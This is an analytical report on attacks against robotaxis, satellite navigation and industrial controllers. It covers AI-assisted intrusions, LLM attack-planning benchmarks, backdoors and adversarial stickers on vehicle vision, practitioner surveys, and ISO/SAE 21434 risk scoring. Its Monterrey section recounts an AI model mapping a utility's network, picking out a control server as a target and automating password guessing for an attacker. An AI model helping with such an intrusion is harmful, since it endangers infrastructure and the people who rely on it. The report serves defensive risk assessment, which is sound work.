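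Ships' crews and pilots have encountered jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation for years, especially near war zones such as the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. In 2017, receivers on ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport. A crew can see that this is wrong, but a false position a few hundred metres from the true one is harder to notice. On an aircraft, the false position may also reach other equipment, such as the system that warns of high ground, which can then raise a false alarm or fail to raise a real one. Pilots can fall back on radio beacons and on inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movements.

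A single transmitter can mislead every unprotected navigation receiver within range, including those of people the attacker isn't targeting, whereas a cone stops only one car. Armed forces often interfere with navigation to keep drones away, and airliners in the area receive the same signals. Europe's Galileo satellites now send data that lets receivers check where a signal came from, but many older receivers can't use it and will remain in service for years.

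Robotaxis that compare camera and LiDAR data with a detailed map should depend less on satellites than a ship in open water does. A small drone without such a map is probably more exposed.

### What incident records miss

Ships and aircraft routinely broadcast their positions, so anyone who collects the broadcasts can detect some interference by looking for sudden jumps. Robotaxi companies don't publish comparable data. The public learns about an attack if the company reports it, a passenger describes it or a bystander films it.

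Waymo had cameras on the cars and knew of about 30 attacks in Denver, but it reported only seven to the police. In one of the Arizona cases, the man who went to the police declined to help prosecute and said he only wanted the incident on record in case it happened to other autonomous vehicles. A police count may therefore be much lower than the number of attacks, and a company's count depends on what it chooses to record and disclose.

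An official record can also get the cause of a crash wrong. On 27 August 2026, before the Denver service opened to the public, a driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had braked for no apparent reason. Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian waiting to cross, as state law requires, and the police cited the rear driver for following too closely. Nothing suggests that the pedestrian meant to cause a crash, but if someone had stepped to the kerb to make the car brake, the police might well have written the same report.

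Observers often have to guess why someone interferes with a robotaxi. The Corolla in Denver belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, and several reporters inferred that the man resents competition from robotaxis. That is plausible but unconfirmed, since nobody had publicly identified him by early December. The motive affects the defence because a protester may stop after a political decision, while someone who finds it funny may stop only when the cars no longer react.

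Failed attempts almost never appear in any record. If someone puts down a cone and the robotaxi drives around it, there is no damage to report and no video worth posting. The 30 stops in Denver could have come from 30 attempts or 300, a success rate of 100% or 10%. Laboratory studies report success rates, but not how many people would try the attack on a street.

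## Recorded attacks on industrial controllers and the attackers' use of AI

In the recorded attacks on industrial plants, AI has mostly been a tool for the attackers. In the incidents described here, the intruders targeted passwords, controllers and operators' displays. None attacked a trained model inside a plant, such as the monitoring networks that researchers have fooled in test facilities. But an attack that hid a fault from a monitoring network could easily pass for an ordinary failure, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

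### The intrusion at a water utility near Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. The company Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine the intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered artefacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

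The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to help plan the intrusion and to write, test and revise the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce structured reports in Spanish. The largest tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as mapping the network and collecting passwords. Dragos found that the modules relied on publicly known techniques and that only the speed of the work was unusual. A program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a fully working one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of development to hours, though it had no human team doing the same job to compare with.

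The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that carries data between the plant and the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. According to Dragos, the attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology and had given the model no background on it. Claude still identified the server as a possible way into the control systems and rated it a valuable target. It studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker entered the control network.

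The server's login page asked only for a password, and the attempt failed because the utility had chosen one that was hard to guess. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* attributes the failure to "decent password hygiene". It also reports that the attacker instructed Claude to attack the server, while Dragos emphasises how much the model did independently. Both accounts can be right if the model identified the target and a person decided to pursue it.

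Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes from the Monterrey case that defences which only keep intruders out will become less effective. Monterrey is an odd example of this, because keeping the intruder out worked there. Dragos also reports that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it judges that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. These more cautious findings carry more weight, because they don't promote its products.

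### The US warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on a widely used family of PLCs. The National Security Agency (NSA) issued the warning with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, gives its number as AA26-231A.

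NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that the attackers used AI for one part of the work, writing and quickly revising the attack scripts. The scripts, based on public information and disguised as ordinary monitoring software, can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program. The attackers could have found and accessed their targets without AI, because they used existing services that scan the internet for connected devices and got into controllers whose owners had left the default access settings in place or barely changed them.

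The agencies call this an active threat, but they don't report that anyone has damaged a plant. They think the attackers are testing their methods on particular controller models and studying the plants, probably to disrupt them later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing. The agencies name no victims or attackers and don't explain how they established that AI had written the scripts. The advisory is therefore good evidence that someone is probing these controllers, but weaker evidence of how much AI has contributed.

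Hardly any of the agencies' advice is specific to AI. They advise owners to list all their Siemens controllers, install security updates after testing them, and block access to the controllers from the internet. They also recommend restricting who can change a controller's program, requiring more than a password for remote access, and looking for activity at odd hours or changes that don't match a work order. Owners are also asked to pass the warning on to contractors, who may have set up remote access that the owner doesn't know about.

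Another campaign shows that attackers hardly need AI to reach a controller. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has connected to exposed Rockwell Automation PLCs using the manufacturer's own configuration software. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), the attackers copied the controllers' project files and falsified data on operators' screens.

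### Counting attacks with physical effects

The most detailed public count comes from Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware that separates control networks from other networks. In *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) found 57 deliberate attacks in 2025 that had physical consequences in industry, transport or infrastructure, down from 76 in 2024. They recommend the kind of hardware that Waterfall sells, so the company gains if the numbers alarm readers. But they reported a fall, and they publish the full list of incidents for others to check.

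The 57 cases cover much more than attacks on controllers. They include any attack that delayed or stopped physical operations, even if it affected only office computers, because a factory that can't process orders may have to stop production. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, probably accounts for most of them. An apparent ransomware attack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month. Another case is a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea after interference with its satellite navigation. States and politically motivated hackers, who usually intend the physical effect, carried out 14 of the attacks, twice as many as in 2024.

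Public reports on 65% of the 2025 incidents gave too little detail to show how the attack affected operations. In earlier years, about 30% of incidents involved direct interference with control equipment. The same share in 2025 would be about 17 attacks, but Ginter and colleagues consider the 2025 data too poor for such conclusions.

Later disclosures can also change a year's total. On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites. Ginter and colleagues left the attack out as a near miss because power and heat kept flowing, although their criteria include equipment damage. In August 2026, Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska (2026), disclosed another attack from the same campaign, in which the intruders used a private mobile-network connection. *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports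 that this attack shut down a steam turbine at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. That would seem to meet Ginter and colleagues' criteria, but the investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska's first report didn't include the attack.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company that also sells industrial protection, counts every incident that an industrial organisation confirmed, whether or not anything physical happened. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) lists 163 such incidents in three months. It describes five of them as attacks on control systems, including two from 2025 that became public only in 2026. Kaspersky's researchers also report that confirmed attacks of this kind have become more frequent. This doesn't contradict the decline Waterfall found, which was mostly in ransomware and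 covers an earlier period.

Both totals come from companies that sell protection. CERT Polska sells no products, but it investigated one campaign and doesn't provide a total. The figures support the view that attacks with physical effects are uncommon compared with ordinary hacking, and that those that damage machinery are rarer still.

### Why knowing the machine matters

Help Net Security attributes this rarity to a shortage of engineering knowledge. Attackers have been able to send commands to an exposed controller for years, but few know which command would destroy the equipment it controls. If this is right, many attackers want to wreck a plant and a fair number can reach its controllers, but most lack the years of industry experience that would teach them how.

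Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026 describes two attacks on Israeli targets that illustrate the argument. In the first, an intruder gained control of a food company's refrigeration system, which used carbon dioxide that circulates partly as a liquid and partly as a gas. The intruder opened valves that should have regulated the flow, letting liquid reach the compressors. Compressors are designed for gas, and liquid hardly compresses, so the machines broke. Carbon dioxide also escaped into the air. Engineers needed most of a week to fit compressors that differed from the originals and rework much of the system.

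Profero, the company that responded to the attack, attributes it to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a front for the Iranian state. The attackers had also changed safety and alarm limits in another refrigeration system, where products could have spoiled if employees hadn't noticed. Changing the alarms along with the process suggests they understood how operators would normally discover the problem.

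The second case is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace analysed it and found functions for raising chlorine levels and water pressure. But an error in the check for whether the malware was in Israel made it delete itself before running them. Even without that error, the chlorine function would only have added some text to a configuration file. The code for communicating with industrial equipment was unfinished. Help Net Security notes that the code for spreading through USB drives did work.

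ZionSiphon supports the argument less clearly than the refrigeration attack does. A programming mistake stopped it, and a language model might have found that mistake without knowing anything about water treatment. The unfinished equipment code is better evidence that the attackers lacked such knowledge, but it could also mean that Darktrace obtained an early version. Kaspersky's researchers favour carelessness and immaturity as the explanation, and call many current attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

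The fast16 sabotage malware, which dates from 2005 but was identified only recently, is at the other extreme. It altered the results of engineering simulations without interfering with physical equipment. One of its functions acted only when the simulated material reached a density typical of compressed uranium or plutonium, so its developers evidently knew a great deal about nuclear weapons.

Attackers need far less knowledge to stop a process than to destroy it. The table compares the refrigeration attack with four others that Kaspersky and Waterfall describe.

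| Target | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli food company | Opened valves in a refrigeration system | Destroyed compressors; most of a week to repair |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Used controls that were open to the internet | Floodgates opened; wrong operation for hours |
| Taiwan's high-speed railway, April 2026 | Sent a false alarm by radio | Four trains stopped for 48 minutes |
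| Water plant in Minot, North Dakota, March 2026 | Put ransomware on a control-room server | About 16 hours of manual operation; water remained safe |
| US fuel tanks | Changed the fuel levels on operators' displays | No physical damage |

The Taiwanese student who stopped the trains needed to understand the radio system, but not how to damage a train. The railway's emergency procedure brought the trains to a halt, much as a robotaxi stops at a cone as a precaution. The attack at Minot had a limited effect because staff could run the plant by hand. The need for specialist knowledge therefore explains why few attackers destroy machinery, but not why there are so few outages. Outages may be rarer than they could be because most criminals want money and most spies want to remain unnoticed.

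Some attackers are also learning how plants work without much help from AI. *OT/ICS Report* (Sivesind, 2026), a summary of Dragos's annual review, describes attackers in 2025 mapping control loops, the combinations of sensor, controller and valve or motor that keep a process at its target. An intruder who studies a plant for months can learn much of what its engineers know.

### Whether AI supplies the missing knowledge

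Kaspersky's researchers expect AI to make up for attackers' lack of expertise. They argue that industrial companies increasingly use public models for engineering problems, that the models accumulate knowledge from this use, and that attackers will eventually exploit that knowledge. The Monterrey case supports only a small part of this prediction. Claude recognised an industrial server and explained why it mattered, but did not get far enough to show whether it could have damaged a pump.

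An attacker needs both general engineering knowledge and knowledge of the particular plant. Textbooks explain that liquid ruins a compressor, for example, so that fact is probably in a language model's training data. But the attacker also needs to know which valve on the screen is which, and what else would react if it opened. A model can't provide these details unless someone supplies the plant's drawings, controller files or data. Researchers who use language models to invent attacks for testing defences supply such material. *AttackLLM* (2025), for example, uses several AI agents to derive attack patterns from a plant's data and design principles.

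In October 2026, the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which asked for a complete attack plan (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. The tests were simulations, and no model carried out its plan.

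Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best foreign model with publicly available parameters reached 36.2%, and its best American counterpart 5.2%. These differences are hard to interpret because Frenos didn't name the models. A low score may mean that a model couldn't plan the attack, or that its safeguards made it refuse. Frenos has a commercial interest in the threat, but its technical chief, Harry Thomas, pointed out that a more capable set-up might have raised the scores.

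Because the models received the target information, the tests mostly measured general knowledge and planning. A real intruder first has to collect that information, then carry out every step on equipment that may not match its documentation. A seven-step plan in which each step independently worked 90% of the time would succeed about 48% of the time. A failed step could also alert the operators.

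The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested whether AI models can carry out the steps of a cyber attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range represents a corporate network and requires 32 steps, and the other represents an industrial control system and requires seven.

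On the industrial range, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three, but these models were the first to complete any steps reliably. On the corporate range, with a limit of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), the average rose from 1.7 steps with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Allowing ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

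AISI's and Frenos's results do not directly contradict each other. Frenos tested planning, and some of its models may have been more capable because it published months after the newest model in AISI's comparison came out. AISI's industrial scores therefore show what models could do in early 2026, and later models may do better. AISI's corporate scores also matter to plants, because an intruder often has to cross the office network first, as in Monterrey.

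An experiment by Forescout, another security company, suggests that AI already saves attackers work in adapting an existing attack on one PLC model to a different model from the same manufacturer. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that this took eight and a half hours and $535.74 in AI usage fees. That figure excludes the time of the experts who had to steer the AI away from dead ends. An analyst rating the feasibility of such an attack could therefore lower the estimate of the time needed, but would still have to count expertise as a requirement.

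In *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026), four frontier language models wrote plans for coordinated attacks on industrial networks, and the researchers evaluated the plans with two network monitoring systems. They also recorded about 24 hours of test-bed data containing 436 attacks, for developers to use in training detectors. These detectors look for an attack's traces on the network, so they can be useful whether a person or a model planned the attack.

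AI may also help experts more than beginners. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers attackers who train a model on an industrial process to predict how it will respond. It concludes that this could reduce the number of failed attacks by advanced groups without improving the work of less sophisticated ones. That conclusion doesn't apply directly to language models, because someone without training can ask them for an explanation. But an attacker who knows little about refrigeration has no good way to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and usually can't rehearse on the victim's plant.

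Operators can't keep general engineering knowledge from an attacker, who can get it from a model or a library, but they have more control over knowledge of how their own plant works. The project files that attackers copied from the Rockwell controllers are valuable because they contain that knowledge, and a language model could help an outsider understand them.

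## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

The public record contains hardly any attacks on trained models in vehicles or plants, but it covers only disclosed incidents. The people who build and protect these machines may know of others, and several research teams have asked them. The samples are small and the participants volunteered, so the answers are better evidence of how practitioners think than of how often attacks happen.

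### How experts build threat models at work

Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021), in *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, interviewed eleven security experts from nine organisations. Five worked for companies that build cyber-physical systems, three for software companies and three for security consultancies. The team had hoped to give them an open-source system and study the threat models they produced. The experts declined, partly because of the time it would take, so the study records what they said they do but can't show how good their threat models are.

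Most of the experts combine several methods. Six use STRIDE, and two use EVITA (a method for onboard vehicle networks) or a variant of it. Attack trees, DREAD (a scheme for scoring threats), PASTA (a process centred on the attacker) and LINDDUN (a method for privacy threats) have one user each. One consultant works from the industrial standard IEC 62443. Experts with an IT background mostly examine threats to data, while those with a background in control systems also analyse how the physical parts can fail. Six experts were concerned about integrity and six about availability, but only one about confidentiality. Combining methods gives a fuller picture, but the experts may have to analyse the same system more than once.

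Knowledge of the threats to one kind of machine transfers poorly to another. Several experts had worked in fields such as mining, transport and power grids, and they often didn't know the physical components when a project began. Some wanted a shared collection of threat patterns and remedies.

The paper's summary also warns that organisations often don't update a threat model after the system changes. The interviews are less clear. Eight of the eleven experts had a process for updates, although some followed it only as a formality. One expert at a vehicle company said carmakers can't update their threat models properly because they don't know all the threats in their suppliers' parts. Another expert re-examines only new components and those they affect. That approach could miss a retrained neural network, which may have the same connections as before but different weaknesses.

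The experts had few ways to check the quality of a threat model. Most thought quality depended on the author's skill, or as one put it, "the expert, nothing else". A few used reviews by colleagues, reviews at project milestones or a list of requirements, though colleagues with the same training may well overlook the same threats. Managers sometimes ask a second expert for a separate threat model, especially after an attack.

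Jamil and colleagues don't report any discussion of trained networks, so their findings concern threat modelling in general. Newer interviews with vehicle and utility staff add little about attacks on AI. According to *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), Jing and colleagues interviewed 15 automotive practitioners. The practitioners found TARA laborious because they lacked automated tools, and they thought the available threat catalogues were unsatisfactory. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026) cites interviews with experienced security experts, which indicated that plants leave many protections unused because the designers misjudged users' needs. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with 27 senior leaders in Australian communications, energy and water, conducted between December 2025 and April 2026, about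 employees' informal use of AI tools, which is a different risk from an attack on a plant's own models.

### How many practitioners have met an attack

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI-based system or workflow at their organisation. The researchers found that most of the incidents described were not clearly attacks on a model.

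| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| An attack on a trained model | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another kind of attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

The five clear cases make up 3.6% of the sample. Three were evasion (altered inputs) and two were poisoning of the training data. One evasion case involved job applicants who spammed a recruitment system. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning, but the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberate. Without those two, the share falls to 2.2%.

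One poisoning case weakens Marchiori and colleagues' argument that carmakers' manual checks make poisoning unlikely. A respondent said that employees labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Checking by hand therefore gives insiders a chance to tamper with the data, though the respondent didn't say what the model was for.

When asked for their most pressing challenge, before the questionnaire mentioned any particular attack, respondents raised attacks on machine learning less often (21 times) than other security threats (35 times). Another 52 mentions concerned data, many of them too vague to classify. About half of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next twelve months was unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% thought it likely or very likely.

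Among the specific attacks, poisoning caused the most concern, as it had in earlier interviews by Kumar and colleagues at 28 organisations. People who dismissed evasion mostly said that an attacker could not reach the input data (11 mentions), that the attack didn't fit their application (10) or that nobody would have a motive (7). The most common reason doesn't apply to a car's camera, which takes its input from a public street. In six other mentions, people considered evasion relevant but not a security issue. An engineer with that view might record a misread road sign as a perception error without asking whether someone had altered the sign.

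The researchers also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the finished model. Respondents rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. A high rating can therefore come from someone who doesn't know whether the attack is possible.

The largest groups of respondents worked in healthcare and IT security, and about a quarter of all respondents may have been academics without industry experience. Even in a random sample of this size, five cases would be consistent with a true share of about 1% to 8%.

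### Who can reach the model

Many respondents had dismissed attacks because outsiders lacked access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) tested that argument by comparing the access assumed in academic attacks with the access companies give. It drew on a survey of 271 practitioners, 9.2% of whom worked for carmakers or their suppliers. The table adds what a car buyer could access.

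| What an outsider might reach | Respondents who reported such access | Buyer of a car |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 7.7% | Only by extracting them from the hardware |
| A way to submit inputs | 39.5% | Yes, by showing things to the camera |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | Only what the car displays and does |
| The training data | 6.6% | Normally no |

A white-box evasion attack requires access to the model and a way to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents reported both. The conditions for a black-box attack existed in 34.6% of cases, but often with a limit on the number of queries. Most of the black-box attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range, while 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 queries and 15.6% allowed any number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic threat models often overstate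 what an attacker can do, and Marchiori and colleagues made a similar argument about automated cars.

That conclusion is weaker for a car on sale, because the manufacturer can't limit how many signs an owner drives past. At one pass a minute, 100 trials would take less than two hours and 1,000 about 17 hours, though clearing the car's memory of earlier signs between passes could add time. The parameters are harder to get, although Tencent Keen Security Lab gained full control of a Tesla's Autopilot computer. Robotaxis and plants are more like the surveyed companies' systems, because outsiders can't buy one and test it in private.

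Blocking outsiders' access to the finished training data also protects it less than it seems to. More than 40% of the respondents who did this had taken at least some of the data from public sources, where an attacker could already have altered it. Almost half of all respondents adapted third-party models, which *VillainNet* suggests is one way a backdoor could get in.

### What vehicle experts consider critical

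In *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles*, De Vincenzi, Pesé and colleagues (2024) surveyed automotive security experts about software-defined vehicles, whose capabilities depend largely on software that the manufacturer can change remotely. They invited 22 experts, and 11 completed a 65-item questionnaire, rating most items from 1 to 5.

Ten of the eleven experts gave a 4 or 5 to insecure APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data and commands. At least eight gave remote updates a 4 or 5, and five gave that rating to malicious code in third-party software. They also rated smart sensors as an important point of attack, but that category doesn't distinguish tampering with a sensor from showing it a misleading scene.

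The practitioners considered criminals and states the most serious attackers and activists the least relevant. That ranking may suit attacks on software updates, but activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars using only traffic cones. A company that applied the ranking to roadside attacks could overlook the people most likely to attempt them.

One respondent's answer changes each percentage by nine points, and De Vincenzi and colleagues call the results only indicative. The group was probably well informed, but it is too small to represent the industry.

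### Whether knowledge increases concern

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and, separately, 15 students. Five of the professionals (about 42%) had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. This figure is not comparable with the 3.6% in the 2022 survey, because a team can find a vulnerability that nobody has attacked. The researchers also recruited through a cybersecurity conference and their university's alumni network, so they probably reached people with an unusual interest in security.

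One paper reports a survey in which professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The evidence for this is poor because the question used to measure concern, as printed in the paper's appendix, is whether machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem. Someone can agree with that without worrying about attacks.

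The 2022 survey provides better evidence. Its 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were significantly more concerned about them than the other 99, and their organisations had more protections in place. Grosse and colleagues asked people to judge their own knowledge and couldn't tell whether knowledge led to concern or concern led people to learn.

Kakkad's team gave 15 students two practical exercises in manipulating the training of a language model. Twelve solved the easier one within the time limit, but none solved the harder one, which required them to corrupt a shop's chatbot through its training data. After the exercises, more students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated than before. The exercises seem to have changed some opinions, but the study didn't test whether the students became better at recognising an attack.

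### Few attacks, or few people looking

Practitioners may show little concern because attacks on trained models are rare. Most companies in the 2023 survey gave outsiders limited access, which Grosse and colleagues suggest may help explain why few incidents are known. Attackers also have easier methods, such as using traffic cones and default passwords.

The 2022 survey offers a partial test of this explanation. If many attacks went unrecognised, people who knew what to look for should have reported more of them, but respondents with that knowledge did not report significantly more circumventions than the rest. However, only 24 people reported any circumvention, and most of those incidents weren't clearly attacks on models. A survey would need about 600 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 3.6% to 7.2%.

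The low numbers could also mean that few people look for such attacks. The two driverless-car cases show how hard it is to infer intent from an image-recognition error. Some of the experts whom Jamil's team interviewed complained of a culture of "publish now and fix later", in which teams sometimes consider only publicly known attacks. Such a team won't look for unfamiliar attacks, which are then less likely to become publicly known. In the 2023 survey, practitioners rated how likely they were to notice an attack, but their answers were spread so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers couldn't use them.

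A lack of attacks seems the more plausible explanation for low concern about models that only a company's own staff can query. For cars, low concern is much weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because anyone can put something in front of the camera and the surveys reached few people who would investigate a misread sign. Attacks on cars' networks may still be rare, but these surveys can't establish that.

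A company could estimate how many attacks it misses by staging attacks on its own vehicles without warning the staff who review incidents. If those staff recorded two real attacks in a year and recognised 18 of 20 staged ones, the true number of real attacks would be about two. If they recognised only one of the 20, it would be nearer 40, though an estimate based on a single success would be very uncertain. The staged attacks would also have to resemble the real ones.

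Reviewing past errors would help too. A car usually can't tell when it has misread a sign, so the company would first have to find misreadings by comparing each car's readings with a map and with other cars' readings. It could then pick 300 unexplained cases at random and have people examine the images and, where possible, the signs themselves. If none of the 300 involved tampering, the true share among all unexplained cases would probably be below 1%. The pattern of errors could also help identify the cause, since an altered sign should mislead similar cars at the same spot until someone removes it, whereas errors caused by low sun should recur at certain times of day.

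UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to submit yearly monitoring reports. If those reports also had to state how many misreadings the manufacturer had checked for tampering, the approval authority could tell whether a manufacturer that reported no tampering had looked for it.

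## How defenders rate and rank the risks

An automotive threat analysis can produce hundreds of attack paths, too many for any manufacturer to address at once. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate the impact of each damage scenario and the feasibility of each attack path, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. Most of these ratings are judgements, and changing one factor by one level can move a threat from the middle of the ranking to the top.

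### Impact, feasibility and the risk matrix

Analysts rate safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts as negligible, moderate, major or severe. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, reproduces the criteria for safety and operational impacts. A severe safety impact means life-threatening or fatal injuries, and a moderate one means light or moderate injuries. A severe operational impact means that a core vehicle function is lost or impaired.

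The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but an annex gives three examples. In the most detailed one, analysts give points for five factors and add them up. A higher total means a harder attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the annex's example values.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and to develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
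| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Analysts then look up the risk value in a matrix. Marques and colleagues reproduce the standard's example.

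| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the standard's headlamp example, the forged signal that switches off the lamps has medium feasibility and a severe safety impact, so its risk value is 4. The attack that keeps the lamps on low beam has low feasibility and a moderate operational impact, so its risk value is 2. These values are ranks, so analysts can't sensibly add or average them.

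The annex's other two methods are simpler. In one, analysts look only at how close the attacker has to be. An attack over a network counts as highly feasible, and one that needs physical access as very low. The other uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for rating software flaws, and calculates

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where V stands for the attacker's position, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to take part. For a physical attack V is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E can't exceed 0.91. Anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. As Breier and Hou point out, both methods therefore rate every physical attack very low, however the vehicle is built. An analyst who classified a ring of traffic cones as a physical attack would give very low feasibility to something that one man did about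 30 times in Denver.

### Three threats scored as an illustration

The scores in the next table are illustrative. They don't come from a manufacturer, and another analyst could defend different ones.

The ring of cones surrounds a stopped robotaxi. The sticker hides a stop sign from a production car. The sticker's designer owns the same model of car and can test on it, but doesn't have the network's parameters. The backdoor makes a sign-recognition network misread a stop sign that carries a trigger. An outsider might plant it by publishing a corrupted network and hoping the manufacturer builds on it, or an employee might plant it during training.

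| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Sticker that hides a sign | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Backdoor, outsider | 19 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 46 | Very low |
| Backdoor, employee | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium |

The sticker and the backdoor could each make a car cross a junction without stopping, so their safety impact is severe. The risk value is 3 for the sticker, 2 for the outsider's backdoor and 4 for the employee's.

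The cones are harder to rate. If nobody threatens the passengers, the safety impact is negligible and the risk value is 1. But a car that can't move has lost a core function, which is a severe operational impact and gives a risk value of 5. Under the criteria that Kühr and colleagues reproduce, an hour's blockage is rated the same as a permanent failure. A team that kept only the highest value for each threat would rank the cones above a backdoor that could kill people, so it makes sense to report safety and operation separately. The analysts might also add a scenario in which someone traps a car to attack its passenger. The safety impact would then also be severe, and both risk values would be 5.

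None of the five factors measures how often an attack works. In the tests on four production cars, attempts to hide signs succeeded completely against some functions and failed against many others. Breier and Hou account for an unreliable attack by adding time for repeated attempts. That suits an attacker working on a computer in a garage, but one who leaves a sticker on a busy road can wait without effort for a vulnerable car to pass.

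The knowledge score is also debatable. The sticker scores 0 because its designer works from published methods and a car that anyone can buy. A team that shared Marchiori and colleagues' trust in secret parameters might rate the required knowledge as confidential. That would raise the total from 24 to 31, reduce feasibility to very low, and lower the risk value from 3 to 2.

### When AI saves the attacker time and skill

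Suppose that AI help lowers the time and expertise scores by one level each, where they can still fall.

| Threat | Total without AI | Total with AI | Feasibility | Safety risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cones | 1 | 1 | High, unchanged | 1, unchanged |
| Sticker that hides a sign | 24 | 8 | Low to high | 3 to 5 |
| Backdoor, outsider | 46 | 41 | Very low, unchanged | 2, unchanged |
| Backdoor, employee | 18 | 12 | Medium to high | 4 to 5 |

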